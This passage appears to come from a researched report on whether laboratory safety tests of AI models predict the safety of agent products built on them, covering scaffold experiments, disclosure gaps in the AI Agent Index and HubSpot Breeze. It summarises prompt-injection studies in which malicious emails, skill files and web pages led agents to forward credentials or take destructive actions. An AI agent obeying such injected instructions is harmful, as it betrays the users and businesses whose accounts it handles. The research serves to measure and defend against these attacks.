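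The aggressive instructions about misconceptions raised all six models' TruthfulQA scores, by 0.4 to 18.7 percentage points. The aggressive instructions about bias lowered all six models' accuracy on BBQ, with drops ranging from 2.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 22.0 points for Mistral Large 2. The models had become too cautious, and when the passage did contain the answer, they replied "unknown" 31.6% of the time, up from 9.4%. The minimal chain changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points in every model, so the number of calls was not the main cause of the drop. If the twelve-person firm added a strongly worded paragraph about fraud to its instructions, its assistant might notice more fraud, or it might treat every late parcel as fraud.

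### The same questions with and without a scaffold

Gringras's main experiment is the most direct comparison of bare models with scaffolded ones. It tested six models, in the versions available in February 2026, on four sets of items. These were BBQ, TruthfulQA, a sycophancy test of whether a model resists repeating the user's opinion, and a combination of XSTest and OR-Bench, which checks that a model refuses unsafe requests but not harmless ones that sound unsafe. Gringras registered most of the design before collecting data, and the analysis covers 60,112 scored answers.

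Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds:

- ReAct lets the model alternate between reasoning and tool calls, for up to five rounds. The tools were a calculator, a text search over the prompt and a scratchpad.
- The multi-agent scaffold sends the model's draft to a second copy of the model, which looks for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content. The first copy can then revise its answer once.
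- Map-reduce tells the model to split the question into smaller ones. Separate calls, the "workers", answer the smaller questions, and a last call combines their answers.

With direct answers, 75.9% of responses were safe. The figure was 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce. Gringras had decided in advance to treat a difference of up to 2 points either way as negligible. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the rate by about 0.8 points, and the confidence intervals lay entirely within that margin. This is stronger than a failure to find a difference, which can simply mean that a sample was too small. The loss with map-reduce was 7.3 points, or one additional unsafe answer for every

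$$\frac{1}{0.073} \approx 14$$

questions.

Most of that loss came from TruthfulQA and BBQ. The TruthfulQA score fell from 83.5% to 64.2%. On ambiguous BBQ questions, DeepSeek V3.2 gave a biased answer 2.7% of the time when asked directly and 28.9% of the time with map-reduce. Scores on XSTest and OR-Bench rose by 8.4 points, as some models refused fewer harmless requests. But Llama 4 Maverick also refused fewer unsafe requests, with its refusal rate falling from 94.4% to 83.2%.

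Gringras attributed much of the loss under map-reduce to missing answer options rather than to models becoming less safe. TruthfulQA and BBQ are multiple-choice tests, but when the model split up a question, it usually left out the options, so the workers were answering a different question from the one on the test. In a sample of runs with detailed logs, half of the 150 original questions contained recognisable options, but none of the 150 prompts to the first worker did, and hardly any of the prompts to the others.

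To check this, Gringras put the options back into every worker's prompt and retested five models on 200 items. Claude Opus 4.6 had given 189 safe answers directly and 157 with map-reduce. With the options restored it gave 186, so

$$\frac{186-157}{189-157} \approx 91\%$$

of the loss disappeared. GPT-5.2 recovered 40% of its loss, and Llama 4 recovered nothing. Part of the effect therefore remains unexplained. A small trial with ready-made software also shows how much the details matter. On the same 50 questions and with the same model, Gringras's map-reduce scaffold cost 28 points, while a version in the LangChain framework that let workers see the original question cost 4.

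The form of the question had a large effect even without a scaffold that broke it up. In another experiment, five models answered 220 items both as multiple-choice questions and in their own words. With free answers, the share that resisted sycophancy rose from 33.7% to 53.3%, the TruthfulQA score from 79.3% to 85.0% and the BBQ score from 94.3% to 99.2%, while the score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell from 85.4% to 76.2%. These gaps of about 5 to 20 points are larger than the average effects of ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold. Some of the difference may come from scoring, since software matched the multiple-choice answers to a key and a language model graded the free ones. Customers don't ask a shopping assistant multiple-choice questions, so a laboratory's multiple-choice score may differ from the product's behaviour even before the model gets tools such as email.

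The averages also hide large differences between models:

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Change with ReAct | Change with multi-agent | Change with map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (without the sycophancy test) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
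| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

On the sycophancy test, map-reduce changed the average by only 0.4 points, but Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 49.0% to 32.2% and Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. Gringras found that the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of test. Scaffolds can still have large effects on individual models, because effects in opposite directions cancel out in the average. A firm that rents one model is affected by the change in that model, whatever the average is.

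These results are weak evidence about how an agent with a mailbox and a payment card would behave. The ReAct scaffold had no access to the outside world, and the model called a tool in only about a quarter of the ReAct runs. None of the tests involved a malicious email or an action that could harm anyone. The biggest drop was on TruthfulQA, but Ren and colleagues found that scores on this benchmark rise closely with general capability, so the drop may partly reflect worse question-answering. Gringras also built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. When that model is excluded from the results, the loss from map-reduce is 5.6 points instead of 7.3, and the small effects of ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold are no longer statistically significant.

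### The same model in different agents

Two other experiments are closer to the shopping assistant because their agents could take actions. They compare agents with each other, so they show whether a model's safety record in one scaffold predicts its record in another.

Wei and colleagues built 120 attack scenarios across software engineering, finance, healthcare, law and computer infrastructure management. Each had a realistic workspace with files, emails and colleagues. The agent did up to 64 turns of ordinary work, encountered hostile material partway through, and then had to write documents or emails in which it might leak something. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the harmful action. The researchers ran five models in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people host on their own computers. Attack success rates ranged from 40.0% for Claude Sonnet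 4.6 to 75.0% for GPT-5.1.

Within one scaffold, the choice of model had a large and consistent effect on safety. The five models ranked in the same order for attacks through skill files, emails and web pages. In every profession, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the safest and GPT-5.1 the most vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded login credentials or took a destructive action, while GPT-5.1 did each in at least 60% of the relevant cases.

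Wei and colleagues then moved Claude Sonnet 4.6 to two other scaffolds: Nanobot, a lightweight agent framework, and NemoClaw, a version of OpenClaw with restricted file and network access, made by the chip company Nvidia.

| Scaffold for Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Skill files | Email | Web pages | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Nanobot | 50.0% | 62.5% | 33.3% | 48.6% |
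| NemoClaw | 58.3% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 45.8% |

The model's weak points seem to change with the framework. A firm that had tested the model in OpenClaw would have worried most about skill files, but in Nanobot email was the bigger problem. Wei and colleagues conclude that safety is a property of the model and framework together.

That may be right, but these numbers are weak evidence for it. If the two sets of results were independent samples of 120 cases, the margin of error on the 8.6-point difference between OpenClaw and Nanobot would be about 12 points either way. Both scaffolds faced the same kinds of attack, which may narrow the margin. The comparisons for a single channel are even less certain because they rest on at most 40 cases each. The counting method is also unclear. Wei and colleagues say they ran each case three times and reported the majority outcome, but 33.3% and 58.3% are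 not possible results for 40 cases. They may have counted individual runs there, or used fewer cases. Only one model was tested on more than one scaffold, so the experiment cannot show whether the five models would rank the same on a different scaffold.

*Boiling the Frog* has better evidence on that point. Bisconti and colleagues ran four of their nine models in other scaffolds as well as their own simple one. The other scaffolds were two self-hosted assistants, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, and two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

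| Model | Attack success in the test's own scaffold | Attack success elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 92.9% | 91.0% in Hermes Agent, 91.0% in OpenClaw |
| GLM 5.1 | 20.6% | 21.8% in Hermes Agent, 23.4% in OpenClaw |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.5% | 24.4% in Claude Code |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 23.1% | 3.8% in Codex |

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GLM 5.1 each kept almost the same rate in three scaffolds, with a gap of about 70 points between the two models each time. The increase for Claude Haiku 4.5 is small enough to be chance, given about 156 cases per model. The results for these three models are good evidence that a model's earlier record still has some value once the model is put in a scaffold, although some of the Gemini runs in OpenClaw needed repair.

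The fall for GPT-5.3 Codex looks like a triumph for OpenAI's scaffold, but in this set-up the agent rarely made the harmless edits either. Bisconti and colleagues had expected that a low attack success rate could mean either good judgement or inactivity, so they also calculated a "safe agency score":

$$\text{SAS} = b \times \max(c - u,\ 0).$$

Here $b$ is the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed correctly, $c$ is the share of harmless tasks in which it changed a file, and $u$ is the share of risky tasks in which it made the unsafe change. An agent scores zero if it does nothing, because $c$ is then zero, or if it makes risky changes as readily as harmless ones. In the test's own scaffold, GPT-5.3 Codex made 91.9% of the harmless changes and 23.1% of the unsafe ones. Its score was 68.5%, the best of the nine models, but it fell to 0.6% in the Codex scaffold.

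### Confounds in comparisons of chat and agents

Earlier studies of agents also reported poor results, and Gringras summarises several of them. In AgentHarm, a test by Andriushchenko and colleagues, leading models working as agents complied unexpectedly often with openly malicious requests. None of the 16 models tested on Agent-SafetyBench scored above 60%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that agents behaved unsafely in 51% to 73% of situations that gave them the opportunity.

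Such figures are good reason to worry about agents, but on their own they don't show that building a model into an agent made it less safe. Showing that requires comparing how the same model handles the same request in chat and as an agent, and it is hard to make that comparison fair.

Safety in text-only use and in agents is hard to compare, partly because the two settings rarely contain the same task. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 40% of the requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in *Boiling the Frog*, but its rate for that subject was 8.9% in a text-only test of unusual attacks. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that its resistance in text may carry over unevenly to work with tools. But the text-only requests were for dangerous content, while those in *Boiling the Frog* were for an agent to weaken an office procedure that guards against danger. An editor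 of office files might reasonably miss the danger in the second kind of request, and so might a chatbot.

Scoring can also create a gap, because chat graders usually read a reply while agent graders may inspect a file. Results can differ even when graders read the same text. An earlier version of Gringras's paper counted refusals with a simple program that searched for typical phrases. When a language model graded the same 11,622 responses, its agreement with the program was only modestly above chance, with a kappa of 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gringras reports that using the program would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

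Incompetence can also make an agent look safer than it is. An agent that cannot find the right button will fail to do harm, and testers may record this as safety. The Codex result would have misled anyone who saw only the 3.8%. A later, more capable model in the same product could then appear less safe when it had only learned to use the tools.

A scaffold also combines software with instructions, as Gringras acknowledges. If a critic's prompt tells the model to look for bias and the bias score changes, the cause may be the prompt, the second call to the model or both. A result for "multi-agent systems" is therefore a result for the particular system and prompt tested.

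Scaffolds can also make a model safer, most simply by withholding permissions. Gringras's critic improved the average TruthfulQA score by 4.1 points and the sycophancy score by 2.1 points, but it reduced accuracy on the BBQ questions with a clear answer from 84.9% to 67.9%. Rosser and Foerster, whose work Gringras cites, used an automated search to design scaffolds for safety and reported an improvement of 79.4%. Yin and colleagues tested agents on 750 tasks for robots or simulated bodies and found that the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did.

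### How far model results predict product results

Large safety differences between models seem to persist when the scaffold changes. If one model obeys nine in ten risky requests and another obeys two in ten, the second will probably remain safer in most products, as GLM 5.1 did. However, this evidence comes from agents and covers only a few models.

Smaller differences between bare models are much less reliable. Gringras's table allows a rough check on the five models that were given all four tests. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest in direct answers and in every scaffold, but its lead over the next model shrank from 11.8 points in direct answers to 1.8 with map-reduce. Llama 4 rose from last in direct answers to second with map-reduce. On the sycophancy test alone, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from first to third. Gringras also estimated how dependable a single combined safety score would be, on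 a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was 0.251, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.879, which is too wide to show whether such a score would be useless or very dependable.

Absolute rates are the test results least likely to hold in a product. A new question format or a paragraph of instructions can change a score by 10 or 20 points, so a model that scores 83.5% on a test will not necessarily behave well 83.5% of the time in a product. The direction of the change is also hard to predict, because scaffolds made some models score better and others worse on identical questions. A builder therefore can't correct for the scaffold just by subtracting a margin from the model's score.

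A model's capabilities probably carry over to an agent better than its tendencies do. If a model can explain how to break into a server, a product built on it probably can too, unless a safeguard prevents it. A model's inability to explain this is weaker evidence that the product can't, because an agent with web search can look up what the model doesn't know. Model-level test results provide barely any evidence about threats the tests didn't include, such as a malicious email or a false memory.

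These findings come from models that developers have replaced or will soon replace, and newer models may perform better in unfamiliar scaffolds. Gringras's software is public, so others can repeat the comparison. Until they do, the twelve-person firm can reasonably use the laboratory's results to rule out a model that did much worse than its rivals. But the firm will have to test the assistant itself to find out how often it follows instructions in malicious emails.

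## How claims about a model come to stand for a product

Customers can come to believe that a laboratory's tests cover a company's agent even if the company never claims this. They can get that impression from reading several documents that are each accurate about their own subject.

### From the system card to the trust page

Suppose the office manager at the design studio spends an afternoon checking the shopping assistant before she connects the company payment card to it. She reads the laboratory's system card first and the firm's own website last.

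| What she finds | What is true | What she might wrongly add |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's system card | Testers tried to misuse the model before its release | They also tried to misuse products built on it |
| The firm's product page: "built on a safety-tested model" | The assistant uses that model | The model's results hold for the assistant |
| A link to the laboratory's safety framework | The laboratory has a plan for managing the risks of its models | Someone applies the same plan to the assistant |
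| The firm's trust page, with a security certificate | An auditor examined how the firm protects customer data | An auditor examined what the assistant does with emails and payments |
| No test report on the assistant | The firm has published no such test | One of the other documents must have covered it |

These documents are all true, but they describe first the model, then the laboratory's plans, and then the firm's handling of data. Readers can easily miss the change because words like "tested" and "audited" recur.

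Real companies publish documents of each kind, and the system card at the start can describe a great deal of work. In OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a scheme in which AI companies report how they manage risks, OpenAI describes how it prepared to launch its model GPT-4o. More than 100 outside red-teamers (people who attack or misuse a system to find its weaknesses), who spoke 45 languages between them, had access to successive snapshots of the model for several months. A firm that rented GPT-4o a year later could truthfully repeat all of this. But the red-teamers could not have tested that firm's instructions, tools or permissions, because the firm had not yet written or chosen them.

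A company that builds on another company's model often documents that model with a list of links. DataRobot sells software for building and running AI applications, some of which use models from other companies. For one of these models, Amazon's Nova Premier, DataRobot's *AI Policy* directs customers to Amazon's terms of service, model cards and summary of training data. Customers need to know whose model they are using, and DataRobot labels the technical documentation as the provider's. A hurried reader might still take model cards listed under DataRobot's name as evidence about DataRobot's own products.

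A company's safety framework can take the place of a test of its product. In the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues list Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as the safety framework for Claude Code. Customers can't learn from that policy how often Claude Code obeys a malicious instruction hidden in a file.

Companies cite audits on their trust pages. In August 2026, HubSpot, which sells the Breeze agents, used such a page to describe its AI as "easy to use and easy to trust". It said its systems were "independently audited" and included the heading "AI you can understand and verify". The surrounding text is mostly about customer data, including encryption, monitoring and how HubSpot uses the data.

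HubSpot's *Trust Center* offers a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor evaluates controls for security, availability and confidentiality, and an attestation on HIPAA, the American law on health data. When HubSpot announced its 2025 SOC 2 report, it said the report included every feature on general release by 30 April 2025, and it named Breeze as one of them. This means that the auditor's work on HubSpot's controls extended to Breeze, but a buyer could easily misread it as meaning that the auditor gave a Breeze agent some work and checked what it did.

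A careful buyer would look for a document about the agent itself, such as Okta's *Auth0 Security AI Agent Model Card* (2026). Okta, which sells software for managing logins, states there that its measures for accuracy and bias "may vary by product and feature" and may include monitoring, data audits and human involvement when necessary. A customer can't tell from that statement which of these measures Okta applies to this agent.

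Salesforce, another business software company, last updated its attestation for an AI sales agent in August 2026. Somebody did test this product, but Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* covers only which tests took place and their scope. Salesforce warns that it "does not contain details of vulnerabilities or findings", and puts the warning in the description above the download, where a buyer would see it. By the test for safety claims set out earlier, Salesforce has corrected the likely misunderstanding, although the buyer still doesn't know how the agent performed in those tests.

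The term "model card" adds to the confusion because companies use it for different things. Salesforce uses it for documents about how trained models perform, and separately lists its help pages on testing and monitoring agents. Okta uses it for a document about an agent, and HubSpot uses it for pages that describe its AI features. A buyer who learned the term from one company would expect the wrong thing from another.

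### How researchers compiled the AI Agent Index

Examples from a few companies can't show how common the pattern is. The AI Agent Index gives a broader picture because it checks for the same information about every agent.

Staufer and colleagues began by asking AI research tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to name the most significant agents, which produced 95 candidates. They compared the list with three others and consulted two experts on the Chinese industry. To enter the Index, an agent had to meet three sets of criteria:

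- Agency: it could work with little oversight, pursue complex goals, change things in its environment and cope with loosely worded tasks.
- Impact: it had at least 10,000 online searches or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, or its developer was worth at least $1 billion, or its developer had signed certain safety commitments or belonged to certain industry groupings.
- Practicality: members of the public could use it for general-purpose tasks without any skill in software engineering.

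Of the 30 agents that qualified, 12 were chat applications with tools, such as ChatGPT Agent, and five were browser agents, such as Perplexity's Comet. The other 13 were enterprise platforms, such as Breeze, where businesses set up their own agents. For these platforms, the researchers described the most capable agent a customer could readily configure.

Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents, or 1,350 in total, on subjects ranging from price and legal domicile to memory and emergency stops. They divided the work by type of field so that one person could apply the same standard to every agent. A second person reviewed every entry, and the team settled 37 disagreements by discussion. They then used a language model with web search to look for errors and checked its suggestions by hand.

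The researchers used only public information, including demonstrations and what they could see by opening an account, and did not test any agent's behaviour. They recorded the features of the agent, not the underlying model, so a test of GPT-4o alone would not count as a test of an agent built on it. This rule makes the Index well suited to showing what a buyer can learn about a product.

Before publication, the researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23% replied at all. The researchers received and incorporated substantive comments on four of the 30 agents.

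### What the Index found

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing (running the agent in an isolated environment), types of risk evaluated, internal safety evaluations, third-party testing, benchmarks, rewards for reporting flaws, and known incidents. Across 30 agents, that makes 240 safety fields.

| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Safety fields with no public information, all agents | 135 of 240 (56%) |
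| Enterprise platforms | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat applications | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Agents whose documents cite a safety framework | 15 of 30 |
| Agents with no disclosed internal safety results | 25 of 30 |
| Agents with no information on third-party testing | 23 of 30 |
| Agents with their own system card | 4 of 30 |

Companies published documents about themselves far more often than safety results for their agents. The researchers found at least one compliance standard, such as SOC 2, for 25 of the 30 agents and a safety framework for 15, but internal safety results for only five. A buyer who reads these documents will therefore usually find a certificate but no test of the agent.

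Enterprise platforms had the largest share of empty fields, although their customers are businesses, many of which presumably vet suppliers before buying. Staufer and colleagues explain that these platforms define safety mainly through compliance and data security. Seven of the 13 platforms described guardrails that customers could set up but did not describe any sandboxing. Customers may therefore have to do part of the safety work themselves, without evidence of how the agent behaves beforehand.

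The best-documented agents came from the large AI laboratories. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent had information in one field each. Developers reported capability benchmark results for nine agents, but often reported no safety evaluation of the same agent.

The researchers also examined the most autonomous agents separately, because a human is least likely to check their unsafe actions. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* puts 13 agents at "frontier levels of autonomy". Developers disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of them: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The researchers credit the same four with having their own system cards.

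The count of four may be too high. The entry for Claude Code cites a section on agentic misuse in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which is a model. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use is a Google model for operating web browsers, and it doesn't appear under that name in the list of 30, though three other Google entries do. If a system card must describe one product as customers use it, only the cards for ChatGPT Agent and Codex clearly qualify.

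The researchers documented outside testing for three agents (Claude, ChatGPT and Codex) and found no information for 23. The other four are less clear and seem to fall in between. For Claude Code, the evidence is an outside benchmark of attacks on tool use, which Anthropic reported in the same model's system card.

Staufer and colleagues warn that documents covering only the model may give regulators and buyers "false assurance". The Index shows that these readers have little other information to rely on, but it doesn't show how many of them draw the wrong conclusion, because nobody asked buyers what they believed.

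### What an empty field means

A field marked "None found" doesn't show whether the developer tested its agent privately. Companies had four weeks to submit corrections, which reduces this uncertainty a little because a company with a published test could have pointed it out. But most didn't reply, and a company with private results had nothing to add to an index of public information.

The total of 135 is an imprecise measure of missing safety evidence, since an empty field for known incidents may just mean that nothing has gone wrong, and the benchmarks field covers capability as well as safety. The counts of agents without internal results or outside testing are a more direct measure of whether a buyer can see how an agent performed.

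Because the Index records only agent features, an empty field for Breeze does not suggest that OpenAI failed to test the model inside it. Buyers could still give OpenAI's model tests some weight, so the Index doesn't show that they have no relevant evidence.

The Index is also limited to prominent agents, so it would almost certainly leave out the twelve-person firm's assistant. The firm is small, and a shopping assistant is probably too specialised. Small firms may publish less than HubSpot because they have fewer staff to write documents, or more because they need to win trust. The researchers relied mostly on documents in English and Mandarin, so they may have missed some in other languages.

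The figures used here come from the later edition, which appeared in conference proceedings in June 2026 and has 227 empty fields. The earlier edition, which the University of Cambridge reported in February 2026, had 198 out of 1,350. In that edition, browser agents were missing slightly more safety information than enterprise platforms (64% to 63%), but in the later one enterprise platforms were clearly missing more. The number of agents with known incidents or security concerns rose from five to eight.

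Both editions describe the situation on 31 December 2025, so the differences must come from how the researchers filled in the fields, not from later changes by the companies. The order of the categories is therefore less certain than the main findings, which are the same in both editions. Each lists 25 agents without internal safety results, 23 without information on outside testing and four with their own system cards. However, the later edition's case study of ChatGPT Agent still gives the number with system cards as two.

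The AI Agent Index's cut-off date is old for products that companies update every few weeks. In June 2026 the Index was still labelled "Updated 2025 Edition" on its home page, and no 2026 edition seems to have followed. For any particular agent, a buyer would need to look at what the company has published since the cut-off.

### HubSpot Breeze

HubSpot's Breeze shows how far a buyer can get by doing that. Staufer and colleagues chose it as their case study of an enterprise platform, and HubSpot has published a fair amount about it.

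According to the researchers, agents in Breeze need a person's approval for actions by default, but agents started by automatic triggers can run without it. HubSpot limits what agents can do mainly through tool permissions and user roles. It also places PurpleLlama, a set of open safety tools from Meta, around the model. The researchers found no documented way to stop a running agent. They thought Breeze's focus on internal databases and company tools created "a natural sandbox" that limited effects on the outside world.

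HubSpot's own descriptions make that last point doubtful. *Breeze Agents*, a HubSpot card online in April 2026, covers 14 agents. The Prospecting Agent carries out personalised outreach to potential customers, and the Data Agent draws on calls, emails, documents and the web. An agent that writes to strangers has effects outside the company, and one that reads emails and web pages can encounter malicious instructions in them.

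For each of the 14 agents, HubSpot gives a short description, a diagram of how data flows through the model and a set of security controls. It matches the controls to three outside frameworks, one from the American standards agency NIST and two from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses. It gives no test results. A related HubSpot card, *Content Generation*, lists controls for the Customer Agent, including rules that the model keeps no data and that nobody trains third-party models on customer data. These rules are useful for protecting privacy, but they don't affect whether the agent will send a customer the wrong refund policy.

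The closest thing to a published safety test is a penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break into a system. In late 2025, HubSpot announced an attestation of a penetration test covering its web application, including the language models behind its AI features. HubSpot said the attestation set out the scope, methods, key findings and fixes. Staufer and colleagues mention a penetration test by PacketLabs, but write that HubSpot provided no methodology or results.

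The two accounts may be compatible. HubSpot keeps some documents behind a login, and readers who aren't customers must accept a confidentiality agreement to open them. If the attestation is one of these, a paying customer could read findings that an index of public information would miss. Even so, a test of "the LLMs" may have involved only typing hostile messages into a chat window, and may not have covered an agent that reads a hostile email and then updates a customer's record.

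According to the one report of what the testers found, Adversa AI's *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks*, PacketLabs judged the overall risk low but found that HubSpot had not fully fixed prompt injection. Adversa sells AI security services, cites the Index's entry on Breeze as its source, and gives two different figures for Breeze's overall score on the same page, so the report needs confirmation. If it is right, the finding matters a great deal to a business that lets Breeze read its email. HubSpot doesn't mention the finding on its AI trust page or on the card for Breeze.

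Adversa also writes that Breeze uses both OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, whereas Staufer and colleagues recorded only OpenAI models. HubSpot chooses the model automatically. If Breeze did gain a second supplier, a customer who had studied OpenAI's system cards before buying would have read nothing about the Anthropic model that now handles some of Breeze's tasks.

Since the Index's cut-off, HubSpot has issued its first SOC 1 report, on controls relevant to financial reporting, and has updated its SOC 2 and HIPAA documents. Public results on how a Breeze agent behaves have come instead from the software review site G2, which ran the Customer Agent four times through a set of 50 customer-service tasks. G2's *HubSpot Breeze Customer Agent* reports that the agent passed an average of 18.5 tasks. A language model rated the agent's answers 83% for accuracy and 69% for compliance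 with policy.

This evaluation tests a product, but mainly for usefulness. G2 gives no points for failed or missing tasks, so the low pass rate may partly reflect tasks the agent never completed for technical reasons. The policy compliance figure is more relevant to safety, since an agent that breaks its employer's rules could promise a refund or reveal an account detail. The figure doesn't show how the agent would respond to an attack.

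Audits support HubSpot's claims about data protection, and a security specialist would probably understand that its trust page is about data. The owner of a small business might take "easy to trust" more broadly and assume that someone had also checked what the agents do. The page does not correct that impression. This is at most the weaker kind of safety washing, and nothing in HubSpot's documents suggests an intent to deceive. HubSpot could prevent much of the misunderstanding by stating, next to the slogan, which agents the penetration tests covered and whether prompt injection still worked.

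## Why evidence about products goes unpublished

Most of the agents in the AI Agent Index had no published safety results. Much of this gap probably has ordinary causes, though some of it may be concealment. Often no single company can test the whole agent as a customer will use it, and a company that has tested its own part may lose sales by publishing what it found.

### Who could test the whole agent

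Staufer and colleagues diagrammed the parts of a deployed agent (the foundation model, scaffolding, outside tools and setting of use) and marked which ones three companies control. OpenAI has the widest reach because it controls the model and scaffold of ChatGPT Agent and can see some of the setting in which the agent works. Perplexity has direct access to the setting because its product, Comet, is the browser where the work happens. HubSpot may see less because licensing constraints can limit its view of the Breeze agents that customers build and run.

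The shopping assistant has the same problem on a smaller scale. The laboratory could test its model against malicious emails, but it would have to guess the twelve-person firm's instructions and tools. The firm could test the assistant with a dummy mailbox and count how often it obeyed malicious emails, but the firm can't look inside the model to find out why. The design studio knows which mailbox and payment card are at stake, but has nobody who could run a test.

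Customers can also change an agent after its builder has tested it. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 agents support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools, and that nine explicitly let users choose between models from different suppliers. If a builder offers four models and ten optional tools, customers can assemble

$$4 \times 2^{10} = 4{,}096$$

different agents before anyone has written an instruction. Nobody will test all of them. A builder could still test the default set-up and a few popular ones, and say which.

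OpenAI's products suggest that a company's control over a product affects whether it publishes evidence about it. OpenAI runs ChatGPT Agent from end to end and published a system card for it. Staufer and colleagues list no such card for AgentKit, OpenAI's platform on which customers build their own agents. The company's staff and presumably its attitude to safety were the same in both cases, but it could test only ChatGPT Agent as a whole.

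But divided control can't be the full explanation. Perplexity controls much of Comet, yet the researchers found no published safety evaluation of it. Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection but did not document how well Comet resists it.

### What a test costs and how long it lasts

Suppose the firm tests its assistant three times on each of 200 malicious emails, because the assistant may respond differently each time. If an employee needs five minutes to check each run, the 600 runs take 50 hours. Repeating this for an update every two weeks would take 1,300 hours a year, which is most of one person's job in a company of twelve. Software can do much of the checking, since a program can detect whether a message left the mailbox, so a real firm might need far less time. It would still have to build the dummy accounts and decide what counts as a failure.

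The number of customers who share that cost matters as much as the cost itself. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a survey of the economics of product information, notes that voluntary disclosure has been less common for local services than for goods with national markets, because collecting the information may cost too much for so small an audience. A foundation model resembles a mass-market car because one system card serves every product built on the model. The shopping assistant has perhaps a few hundred customers, and the studio's configuration has one. Even if everyone were honest, one would expect much more evidence about models than about products.

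Frequent updates also make results go out of date quickly. Gringras's experiments showed that a paragraph of new instructions can move a score by 10 or 20 points, so a score from March may not describe the assistant in use in June. A careful firm might withhold an old result for fear of misleading people, but it could avoid most of that risk by publishing the date and version with the score.

### How responsibility passes to the customer

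Contracts and usage policies can assign responsibility for making an agent safe without specifying who will test it. Staufer and colleagues found that consumer agents typically limit what their tools can do, while platforms for building agents, including Zapier, Salesforce and AgentKit, generally provide optional guardrails and little information about built-in ones. Enterprise platforms also tend to leave it to customers to tell people they are dealing with an AI system. In their study of HubSpot, the researchers call the general pattern "safety delegation".

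Some of this is sensible. A hospital and a florist need different limits on what an agent may send, and each knows its own needs better than a software company does. A contract that makes the customer responsible for setting approvals therefore gives that decision to the better-informed party.

However, a contract can't transfer evidence that nobody has gathered, or the skill to gather it. If the studio accepts responsibility for what the assistant sends, its office manager needs to know how often the assistant obeys malicious emails, and only the firm is in a good position to find out. The laboratory can correctly say that it doesn't control the product, and the firm that it doesn't control the settings. Staufer and colleagues warn that no single party may bear clear responsibility, and they suggest sharing more information and risk. For the studio, that could mean a contract under which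 the firm hands over its test results along with the duty to choose safe settings.

### When silence counts as bad news

None of this explains why a firm that has run a test would keep the result to itself. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a well-known economic argument that it shouldn't.

In a simple model, one agreed test scores every shopping assistant from 0 to 100, scores are spread evenly over that range, and customers pay in proportion to the score they expect. Everyone knows that every firm has its score, and proving a score costs nothing. If all firms stayed silent, customers would expect the average score of 50, so every firm above 50 would gain by publishing. The firms still silent would then average 25, so every firm above 25 would publish too. The next average is 12.5, and this process, which economists call "unravelling", continues until only a firm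 with a score of zero has nothing to gain from publishing. Customers therefore learn every firm's score without any government requiring firms to publish.

The argument depends on customers knowing that the silent firm has a score. Ronald Dye dropped that assumption in 1985, and *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) developed the idea further. Investors who hear nothing from a company's managers can't tell whether the managers have bad news or no news, so managers with bad news can stay silent without revealing that they have it.

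Suppose only a share $p$ of the firms have tested their assistants, and that testing is unrelated to how good an assistant is. Firms that tested publish any score above some threshold $t$. Two groups stay silent:

- the untested firms, a share $1-p$ of all firms, with an average quality of 50
- the tested firms that scored below $t$, a share $p\,t/100$, with an average of $t/2$

The average quality of a silent firm is therefore

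$$A(t) = \frac{50(1-p) + p\,\dfrac{t}{100}\cdot\dfrac{t}{2}}{(1-p) + p\,\dfrac{t}{100}}.$$

A firm that scored exactly $t$ must be indifferent between publishing, which earns it $t$, and silence, which earns it $A(t)$. Setting $A(t) = t$ and rearranging gives

$$p\,t^2 + 200(1-p)\,t - 10{,}000(1-p) = 0,$$

and the positive solution is

$$t = 100 \times \frac{\sqrt{1-p}}{1+\sqrt{1-p}}.$$

| Share of firms that have tested | Tested firms stay silent below | Share of all firms that are silent | Share of silent firms that are hiding a score |
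|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48.7 | 95% | 5% |
| 50% | 41.4 | 71% | 29% |
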